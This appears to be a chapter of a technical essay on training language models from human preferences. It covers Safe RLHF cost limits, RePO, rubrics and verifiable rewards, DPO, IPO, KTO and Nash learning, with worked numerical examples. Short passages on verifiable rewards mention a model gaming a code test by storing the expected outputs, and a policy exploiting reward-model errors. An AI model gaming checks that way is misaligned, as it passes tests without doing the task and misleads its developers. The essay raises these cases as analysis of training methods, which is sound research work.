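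The rule for adjusting $\lambda$ leads training towards this mixture. Under B the average cost is below the limit, so $\lambda$ keeps falling. Once $\lambda$ drops below 2/3, A becomes the best policy. Its average cost exceeds the limit, so $\lambda$ rises again. If training switched fully to the best policy each time, it would spend about a third of its steps on A.

The average limit also conflicts with the independence axiom, because it ranks the mixture of A and B above B. A developer who rejects A and accepts B prefers B to A, so by that axiom she should prefer B to any mixture of the two.

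### When safe answers pay for harmful ones

A language model mixes policies whenever it samples answers, and it also answers many different prompts. Suppose half the prompts ask for recipes, and their answers always have a cost of −2. The model can then follow policy A on all the other prompts and still average −0.5. So whether an answer to a dangerous question is acceptable depends on how many recipe prompts the developers put in the training set. More generally, Shakerinava and colleagues write that when average cost is limited, the best policy may depend on where the agent is likely to start.

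Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call the offsetting "safety compensation". In their example, a model gives two answers with costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of 0, although the second answer is harmful. The scale of the cost makes this worse, because an answer with a cost of −4 already has less than a 2 per cent chance of a harmful label. Lowering its cost to −10 hardly changes that chance, but it lowers the average from 0.5 to −2.5, which brings the model within the limit.

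Their remedy, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), replaces each cost with $\max(C,0)$, so safe answers count as zero in the average. The values of A, B and C become $5-\lambda$, 4 and 2. Any $\lambda$ above 1 then selects B, and mixing in some of A lowers the value. RePO never reduces $\lambda$ during training, but the researchers cap it for stability, so a large enough reward can still outweigh the penalty for a harmful answer.

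Peng and colleagues compared models with the reward and cost models that Dai and colleagues had released:

| Starting model | Method | Average cost | Answers with cost at most 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.08% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.46% |

The Llama model trained with Safe RLHF kept its average cost well under the limit, but the cost model still rated nearly a quarter of its answers harmful. RePO reduced that share to under a tenth, and its answers also scored higher for helpfulness. However, these harmfulness ratings came from the same cost model used in training. On other prompts, GPT-4 rated only 72 per cent of the RePO-trained Alpaca model's answers and 69 per cent of the Llama model's as safe, though the figures for Safe RLHF were far lower, at 51 and 46 per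 cent.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares the whole range of a model's costs with that of the model before training. It sorts each model's answers by cost and compares them rank by rank, from safest to worst. Adding a constant to every cost doesn't change the comparison, so the cost scale needs no fixed zero. The method, RAD, requires the improvements to add up to a set amount, which was 10 in the experiments.

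In its basic form, however, the requirement counts only the ranks that improve. A model that lowered the cost of the safer half of its answers by 20 and raised the cost of the rest by 5 would satisfy it. The researchers expect these increases to shrink towards zero during training, and they also offer versions that give more weight to the worst answers. With the version that counts only the worst answers, 97 per cent of answers were classified as safe by the cost model, compared with 93 per cent for Safe RLHF. The basic version reached 92 per cent and another version 88 per cent, so the paper's claim of a consistent improvement is too strong.

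A third method, introduced by Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, also limits the average cost but guards against a model meeting the limit by luck. It trains the model with a margin for statistical error, then tests it on held-out prompts. If the upper end of the confidence interval for the model's average cost is above the limit, the algorithm returns no model. They prove that the probability of returning a model whose true average cost exceeds the limit is no higher than a level the developer chooses, under standard statistical assumptions and provided the mix of prompts is the same in use as in testing.

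Their proof concerns the cost model's average output. They trained the cost model on comparisons alone, without the label terms, but kept a limit of 0. The mathematics is sound, but without the labels the zero point of the cost scale is arbitrary. Adding the same constant to every cost would fit the comparisons equally well, but could change whether a language model meets the limit.

Other researchers have studied whether training reaches the best policy within the limit. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the evidence for earlier methods as purely empirical, and proves that two new algorithms, which don't fit a reward model, converge. Algorithms like these may collect feedback by trying altered policies on people. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) therefore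 requires every policy used during training, including the altered ones, to meet the limits.

### Price, limit or priority

A developer who wants neither to trade harm against reward nor to set a limit on harm could compare policies on harm first and use reward only to break ties. The result then depends heavily on how she measures harm. If she ranks A, B and C by cost, C comes first at −2, and she gives up half of B's reward to make safe answers even safer. If she instead ranks them by their share of harmful answers, B and C may tie at zero, and B wins on reward.

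Shakerinava and colleagues compare the three treatments using an agent that has to reach a target on the far side of an unsafe region. If risk is weighed against reward, the agent cuts through a corner of the region when the shorter path is worth the risk. A risk limit above zero can lead to the same shortcut. If safety has absolute priority, or the limit is exactly zero, the agent goes all the way round.

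Absolute priority breaks the continuity axiom, as Arnauld and Nicole's view of salvation did. In the medicine example, a woman might prefer the correct dose to a referral to a pharmacist, but accept no chance of a dangerous dose. She would then prefer the referral to any gamble between the correct and dangerous doses, however small the risk, so no such gamble would be exactly as good to her as the referral.

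A very large penalty can't reproduce this. If the correct dose is worth 1, the referral 0.5 and the dangerous dose minus a million, the gamble has a higher expected value than the referral whenever the chance of the dangerous dose is below about one in two million. A larger penalty only lowers that threshold.

She needs two numbers for each outcome, and Shakerinava and colleagues prove that two are enough when there is one level of disaster and her preferences among safe outcomes satisfy all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Each safe outcome gets $(0,u)$, where $u$ is its ordinary utility, and the disaster gets $(-1,0)$. The first entry of a lottery's average is minus the probability of disaster, and she compares the second entries only when the first are equal. A policy with a one-in-a-thousand chance of giving the dangerous dose has a first entry of −0.001, so she prefers the referral,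 however useful the policy's other answers are.

Because these preferences still satisfy independence, mixing an unsafe policy with a safe one doesn't help. Shakerinava and colleagues also show that, with suitable discounting, some policy that never chooses at random is best from every starting state. Adding recipes to the training set would therefore not make a dangerous answer acceptable. A limit on average cost violates both independence and continuity, so it doesn't rule out either effect.

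But two models will hardly ever have exactly the same chance of giving a harmful answer, because a language model normally gives some tiny probability to almost any text. The developer would then choose the model with the lower chance, even if the difference were one in a billion and the other model were far more helpful. She would also have to estimate that chance with a cost model. The cost models that Dai and colleagues used in their second and third rounds matched the safety labels about 85 per cent of the time.

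Shakerinava and colleagues accept that absolute priority suits only objectives that nobody would trade off, and that these may be uncommon. Avoiding wrong medical advice doesn't seem to be one of them. People can also come to harm if they get no answer about a dose, so a rule against any chance of a wrong answer may not minimise harm.

### Answers that a program or a checklist can mark

A safety label judges an answer against a standard instead of against another answer. Developers increasingly use such standards to train for ability as well as safety. In 2024 the Allen Institute for AI used a program to mark answers when training Tülu 3, an open language model, and called this method "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". For a maths problem, the program gives a fixed reward if the model's final answer matches the known solution, and nothing otherwise. In January 2025 the Chinese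 company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained with rules of this kind. DeepSeek avoided a learned reward model because the policy might learn to exploit the reward model's errors.

Rewards that only mark an answer right or wrong solve part of the problem of spacing. On a single problem, any two numbers will rank policies by their probability of answering correctly, as long as a right answer gets the higher number. The spacing matters again when training covers several problems, because someone has to decide whether a hard proof counts for more than simple addition.

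For arithmetic, the check does replace preferences in an important sense, because the product of 17 and 23 is 391 whether or not an annotator likes the answer. But people still chose to score only the last line, so a lucky guess scores as high as a sound argument. The gap between the check and its purpose can be wider for computer programs. A programmer who wants a function that sorts any list might test it on three lists, and a model could get full marks by storing the three correct outputs.

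Most requests have no single correct answer. For some of them, developers use rubrics, which are lists of criteria with points attached. OpenAI's HealthBench, a test of medical conversations released in 2025, uses criteria written by doctors and worth between −10 and 10 points each. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, published the same year, Anisha Gunjal and colleagues trained models on rubrics for medical and scientific questions, using a language model to score the answers. How that model applies the criteria may depend partly on earlier training on human preferences.

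Suppose a doctor writes a rubric for the question about the medicine. An answer gets 5 points for the correct adult dose, 3 for clear language, and −6 for leaving out a warning to people with liver disease. An answer that gives the dose clearly but omits the warning scores 2 and beats a referral to a pharmacist, which scores 0. Good features have offset a harmful one within a single answer, as they did across prompts in Safe RLHF. The doctor could instead give no marks to an answer without the warning, which would turn the penalty into a limit. Either way, she has to decide how much the omission matters, and no program can check that decision.

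Rubrics therefore move much of the human judgement from comparing answers to writing the criteria. A colleague can read the −6 and dispute it, whereas a reward model's weighting of the same omission is hidden among its parameters. But the doctor chooses her marks before she has seen what the model will do to earn them. If the trained model starts adding liver warnings to answers about toothpaste, she will have to change the marks and train it again.

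## Direct preference optimisation and Nash learning

InstructGPT's developers turned comparisons into scores, then used the scores to train the language model. In 2023 two groups of researchers proposed ways to train on comparisons without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) keeps the Bradley–Terry model but rewrites the score in terms of the language model's own probabilities. Nash learning from human feedback does not assume that each answer has a score of its own.

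### Solving for the reward

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began with the formula that we derived for RLHF's best policy under a KL penalty:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\rho(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

with $\rho$ for the starting model and $\beta$ for the penalty's weight, as before. The formula is hard to use directly because $Z(x)$, which makes the probabilities add up to 1, is a sum over every possible answer. Rafailov and colleagues turned it round and solved for the reward:

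$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two answers' scores. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so both scores contain the same $\beta\log Z(x)$, and it cancels. What remains depends only on probabilities that a language model can calculate. We can therefore replace $\pi^*$ with the model in training, $\pi$, and adjust its parameters to make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss for a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ is

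$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\rho(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\rho(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

Take answers P and Q again, with equal starting probabilities and 60 per cent of annotators choosing P. The loss is lowest when $\beta\log(\pi(P)/\pi(Q))=\ln 1.5$. With $\beta=0.1$, the model then gives P 98 per cent of the time. This is also the best policy when a reward model is trained first and reinforcement learning follows.

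Each update makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, by an amount that depends on how wrong the model's implied scores are. A comparison gets a weight of 0.12 if those scores favour the chosen answer by 2 points, and 0.88 if they favour the rejected answer by 2 points. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the language model could degenerate.

DPO takes much less computation than reinforcement learning because the model doesn't have to write any answers during training. In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues reported that DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than the usual reinforcement learning algorithm, and did at least as well on summaries and single replies.

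### The reward inside the language model

The subtitle of the DPO paper is "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model". DPO still has a reward, but expresses it in terms of the trained model and the starting model. Anyone who has both can calculate a score, $\beta\log(\pi/\rho)$, for any answer. In the example, P scores 0.07 and Q scores −0.34, a gap of 0.41, which corresponds to a 60–40 split under the Bradley–Terry model.

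Rafailov and colleagues call two rewards equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt. Adding 100 to every poem's score, for example, gives an equivalent reward. Equivalent rewards predict the same choices, and Rafailov and colleagues prove that they also lead to the same best policy under the KL penalty. They also prove that, under mild assumptions, every reward is equivalent to one of the form $\beta\log(\pi/\rho)$, so DPO can represent any preferences that a Bradley–Terry reward model can.

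This form picks the one reward in each group of equivalent rewards for which $\log Z(x)$ is zero. A score of 0 then means that the trained model and the starting model are equally likely to give the answer. In Safe RLHF, people's safety labels set the zero of the cost, but here the starting model sets the zero of the score, so a positive score doesn't mean that anyone found the answer acceptable.

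One drawback of dropping the reinforcement learning stage is that DPO's loss covers only the answers in the dataset. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that DPO controls the ratio between two answers' probabilities but doesn't keep either probability near its starting value. Suppose the starting model gives answers P, Q and R probabilities of 30, 30 and 40 per cent, and annotators compare only P with Q, preferring P 60 per cent of the time. With $\beta=1$, probabilities of 36, 24 and 40 per cent fit those preferences exactly, but 6, 4 and 90 per cent fit them equally well, although nobody has judged R. In ordinary RLHF, the reward model would give R a score, perhaps a low one, and the KL penalty would discourage the shift towards it.

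### When every label agrees

A 60–40 split is an easy case because a finite gap in score fits it best. When each pair has only one label, the recorded vote is always unanimous, and a larger gap always fits better. Developers can keep a separate reward model's scores finite, and $\beta$ then limits how far the language model follows them. In DPO, the loss keeps pushing up the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one, whatever the value of $\beta$. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) describes the learned reward as an important source of regularisation that DPO removes.

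Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO) in 2023 to deal with this. They dropped the Bradley–Terry assumption and maximised the chance that the model's answer beats an answer from some fixed model $\mu$, minus a KL penalty with weight $\tau$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\mu}\big[p(y\succ y')\big]-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho).$$

A probability can't exceed 1, so unanimous labels no longer call for an infinite reward. For a single comparison, the loss becomes

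$$\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_w)\,\rho(y_l)}{\pi(y_l)\,\rho(y_w)}-\frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^{2},$$

which asks the log-odds of the chosen answer to rise by a fixed step of $1/(2\tau)$ and no further. With $\tau=0.1$, and P and Q equally common at the start, unanimous labels lead to odds of 148 to 1 for P. A 60–40 split leads to odds of 2.7 to 1, because steps in opposite directions partly cancel.

IPO still has a reward. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) writes IPO as ordinary RLHF in which an answer's reward is its average chance of beating the starting model's answers. The Borda count also measures average success against the alternatives. IPO therefore keeps a version of Borda's rule, even though it drops the formula that led to that rule in standard reward models.

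The fixed step can also be too short. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that if the starting model favours the rejected answer strongly enough, IPO can reach zero loss while the rejected answer is still more likely. With $\tau=0.1$, this happens when the rejected answer starts out more than 148 times as likely. Two 100-token answers can differ this much if each token of the preferred answer is only about 5 per cent less likely than its counterpart in the rejected answer.

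### One answer and a thumbs-up

Chatbot users often give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to a single answer, without seeing another to compare it with. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, which learns from such labels. In Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, people value an outcome as a gain or loss from a reference point, and losses count for more than equal gains. With the typical parameters that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992, a gain of $100 has a value of about 58 and a loss of $100 about −130.

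KTO replaces the dollars with $s=\log(\pi/\rho)$, which measures how much more likely training has made an answer. The reference point $z_0$ is the average of $s$ over the model's own answers, which equals the KL divergence of $\pi$ from $\rho$. Training tries to raise a total to which each desirable answer contributes $\sigma(\beta(s-z_0))$ and each undesirable one contributes $\sigma(\beta(z_0-s))$. If the model raises the probability of good answers in a crude way, $z_0$ rises too and the total does not increase. A thumbs-up places the answer on one side of a boundary, as a safety label does in Safe RLHF.

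KTO uses less of Kahneman and Tversky's psychology than its name suggests. Ethayarajh and colleagues leave out prospect theory's treatment of probabilities, and by default they give gains and losses equal weight, which removes loss aversion. No annotator chose between gambles over answers. KTO keeps the reference point and a curve that flattens at both ends. When they replaced the curve with a straight line, the model's score on a set of hard reasoning tasks fell from 52.6 to 6.1. The curve's success is weak evidence that annotators value answers in this way, because the curve also makes training ignore examples with extreme scores, some of which are mislabelled.

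KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, with GPT-4 as the judge. In one test, Ethayarajh and colleagues kept a single answer for each prompt, which removed 72 per cent of the data. KTO's answers beat the reference answers 63.1 per cent of the time, against 60.0 per cent for DPO trained on the full pairs. Each figure has a margin of error of almost 4 points, so KTO did about as well as DPO with much less data.

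Ethayarajh and colleagues also prove that DPO's best policy can favour the answer that most people reject. Suppose the starting model gives Q twice as often as P, $\beta$ is 1, and 60 per cent of annotators prefer P. Under DPO's best policy, the odds of P over Q are then $0.5\times1.5=0.75$, so Q remains more likely. RLHF's best policy has the same odds, because the KL penalty keeps it close to the starting model. Ethayarajh and colleagues contrast this with KTO, whose update raises the odds of P, but DPO also raises them, from 0.5 to 0.75.

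### A cycle of three answers

DPO, IPO and KTO all attach one score to each answer, which can't represent a group that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Suppose annotators compare each pair equally often, with these results:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| B | 10% | – | 60% | 35% |
| C | 60% | 40% | – | 50% |

The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are 0.42 for A, 0 for C and −0.42 for B. They predict that 60 per cent of annotators will choose A over C and that 60 per cent will choose C over B. In fact, 60 per cent choose C over A and 60 per cent choose B over C. A language model trained on these scores with a small KL penalty would nearly always write A, even though most annotators prefer C to A.

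*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) replaced the reward model with a preference model, which takes two answers together and returns $\mathcal{P}(y\succ y')$, the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. This model can represent all three percentages in the table, and it would give the same 40 per cent for A against C even if the dataset contained mostly other pairs. Bradley–Terry scores, in contrast, depend on the mix of pairs. If most of the comparisons were between A and C, the fit would rank C first.

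Without scores, "best" needs another definition. Munos and colleagues look for the policy whose worst result against any other policy is as good as possible:

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}\;\mathcal{P}(\pi\succ\pi').$$

This describes a game in which two players each write an answer and a randomly chosen annotator picks the winner. Neither player can guarantee winning more than half the time, since the other could copy her policy. In 1928 von Neumann proved a theorem which implies that some policy guarantees winning at least half the time. If both players use such a policy, neither can gain by changing hers. This situation is called a Nash equilibrium, after the mathematician John Nash.

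For the answers in the table, the Nash policy writes A and B with probability 1/6 each and C with probability 2/3. To check this, count an answer that meets itself as winning half the time. Against the mixture, the three answers then win with probabilities of

$$\begin{aligned}
A:&\quad \tfrac16(0.5)+\tfrac16(0.9)+\tfrac23(0.4)=0.5\\
B:&\quad \tfrac16(0.1)+\tfrac16(0.5)+\tfrac23(0.6)=0.5\\
C:&\quad \tfrac16(0.6)+\tfrac16(0.4)+\tfrac23(0.5)=0.5.
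\end{aligned}$$

None of the three beats the mixture, so no other mixture of them does either. Always writing C would be worse, because B beats C 60 per cent of the time.

In a cycle of three answers, each answer's probability is proportional to the winning margin between the other two. If A beat B by only 60 to 40, the policy would write each answer a third of the time. As A's win over B grows to 90 per cent, the policy writes A less often, because C, which beats A, becomes more useful. This makes sense in a game against an opponent who looks for weaknesses. It's harder to justify for a chatbot, whose user reads one answer and isn't comparing it with an opponent's.

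Munos and colleagues also argue that Nash policies suit a diverse population. In their example, three groups of nearly equal size have preferences that form a cycle when pooled. A tiny change in the groups' sizes makes RLHF switch from always giving one answer to always giving another, while the Nash policy still gives each answer about a third of the time. The contrast is smaller in practice, because with a KL penalty a tiny difference in score hardly changes the language model. The Nash policy also doesn't protect minorities in general. With only P and Q to choose from and no KL penalty, it always gives P, the majority's choice.

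### Training against a moving opponent

Munos and colleagues find the equilibrium with an algorithm called Nash-MD. For each prompt, the current model generates one answer, and an opponent that blends the current model with the starting model generates another. The preference model estimates the probability that the first answer is better. The reward is that probability minus one half, together with a KL penalty. Training again uses a single number to score each answer, but the score is relative to a particular opponent and changes as the opponent changes.

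With the KL penalty, the game has exactly one equilibrium. Munos and colleagues prove that Nash-MD approaches it when the policy is a table of probabilities that the algorithm can adjust individually. The proof doesn't extend to neural networks, so they rely on experiments for language models.

Munos and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts and had a larger language model, PaLM 2, judge the results. The best Nash version beat an RLHF model 59.8 per cent of the time. A version trained only against the starting model beat that model 94.3 per cent of the time, but it beat the RLHF model only 14.8 per cent of the time. This is some evidence that learning to beat one fixed opponent isn't enough, and IPO's objective also uses a fixed opponent. Munos and colleagues hadn't tuned each method's settings, and they warn that the comparison with RLHF isn't fair because the two approaches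 relied on different learned models.

### When can a reward represent a majority?

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, argue that cycles like the one in the table are almost unavoidable. They require only that a reward give the higher score to whichever answer a majority prefers, a much weaker condition than the Bradley–Terry formula. They prove that, if no vote is tied, such a reward exists exactly when the majority's preferences contain no cycle. In a cycle, each answer would have to score higher than the next, so the first would have to score higher than itself. Without a cycle, some answer beats all the others, so we can give it the top score, set it aside and repeat with the rest.

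They then calculate how likely a cycle is. They assume at least three annotators, each with a strict ranking of all the answers, drawn at random and independently of the others. In the simplest version every ranking is equally likely. With three annotators and three answers, there are 216 combinations of rankings, and 12 of them produce a cycle, which is a chance of 1 in 18. Thirty answers contain ten separate groups of three, each with its own 1-in-18 chance, so the chance of at least one cycle is at least

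$$1-\left(\tfrac{17}{18}\right)^{10}\approx 44\%.$$

With 300 answers, the chance of a cycle is above 99 per cent. Liu and colleagues prove that the chance of avoiding a cycle shrinks exponentially as the number of answers grows. The result still holds when some answers are stronger than others, provided their strengths stay within fixed bounds and the rankings follow Luce's model.

They conclude that reward models can't fully capture human preferences. I think their assumptions support a narrower conclusion. In Luce's model, a randomly drawn person prefers one answer to another with exactly the probability that the Bradley–Terry formula gives. A reward model therefore fits the population perfectly, and the cycles appear because a panel of three or forty people is a small sample from it. Among hundreds of answers of similar quality, some of the panel's majorities will differ from the population's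 by chance. A reward model that smoothed out these differences would still describe the population correctly, though it would misdescribe the panel. The theorem matters most to a developer who wants to satisfy those particular annotators.

A cycle may also be harmless. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, three answers form a cycle but a fourth narrowly beats each of them. The Nash policy always gives the fourth answer, and a Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons also ranks it first. Liu and colleagues prove that the Nash policy always gives the same answer exactly when one answer beats all the others. Under the same assumptions, such winners become rare as the number of answers grows, though more slowly. With three annotators, having a hundred times as many answers makes a winner about ten times less likely.

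### Cycles in groups and in individuals

The usual preference datasets are poorly suited to measuring how often cycles occur. InstructGPT's contractors ranked answers, and a ranking can't contain a cycle. Pooling different people's judgements can produce cycles, but finding them requires several people to judge the same three answers, which seldom happens.

Elections provide better counts. A 2014 review by the political scientist Adrian Van Deemen found cycles in 25 of 265 elections, or 9.4 per cent. That share may be too high, because researchers are more likely to write about an election with a cycle than about one without. When Liu and colleagues randomly chose the shares of the six possible rankings of three answers, about 6 per cent of the results were cyclic. Both figures describe cycles that arise when we pool different people's preferences.

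In 1969 Amos Tversky looked for cycles in the preferences of individuals. He used a series of gambles in which each offered a slightly smaller prize than the one before and a slightly better chance of winning it. Some people chose the larger prize when two gambles were neighbours in the series, but the better chance when the gambles came from opposite ends. Tversky had selected his eight subjects from 18 students because they showed signs of this pattern in a first session, so his experiment shows that such cycles are possible but not that they are common. In 2011 Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober argued that most such evidence fits people who waver between several rankings, each of which is consistent.

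Their reasoning also applies to the table. A person with a strict ranking can agree with at most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". The shares of people who agree with each statement can therefore add up to at most 200 per cent if everyone has a strict ranking. In the table they add up to $90+60+60=210$ per cent. If the same annotators judged all three pairs, at least a tenth of them must have given circular judgements. In Condorcet's classic example, by contrast, equal groups rank the answers ABC, BCA and CAB. Two thirds of the people agree with each statement, so the shares add up to exactly 200 per cent, and the cycle comes entirely from pooling their rankings.

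If cycles come from pooling different groups' preferences, a developer who can tell the groups apart could give each group its favourite answer. If an individual annotator's choices form a cycle, she should first check whether the annotator misread the question or had no preference to report.

### What developers use

DPO has become a standard tool among developers who publish their training methods, usually alongside reinforcement learning. The Allen Institute for AI used it before reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards in Tülu 3, and again in Olmo 3 in November 2025. Meta reported in April 2025 that it trained Llama 4 with a light DPO stage after reinforcement learning. The companies behind the leading closed models publish much less about their training methods.

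Researchers also use DPO as a baseline. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) keeps the standard DPO loss so that any improvement must come from its choice of training pairs. Other work builds on KTO, such as *MR-Align* (2025), which aims to make reasoning models more accurate about facts.

Nash learning appears mostly in research papers. *Direct Nash Optimization* (2024) keeps general preferences as the payoff of the game, and *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies the same idea to models that generate images. One obstacle is the computation required, since a preference model has to compare answers in pairs. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged, draws several answers to a prompt, and computes a Nash mixture of them. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of answers, so comparing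 every pair among 20 answers takes 190 judgements, while a reward model would need 20 scores.
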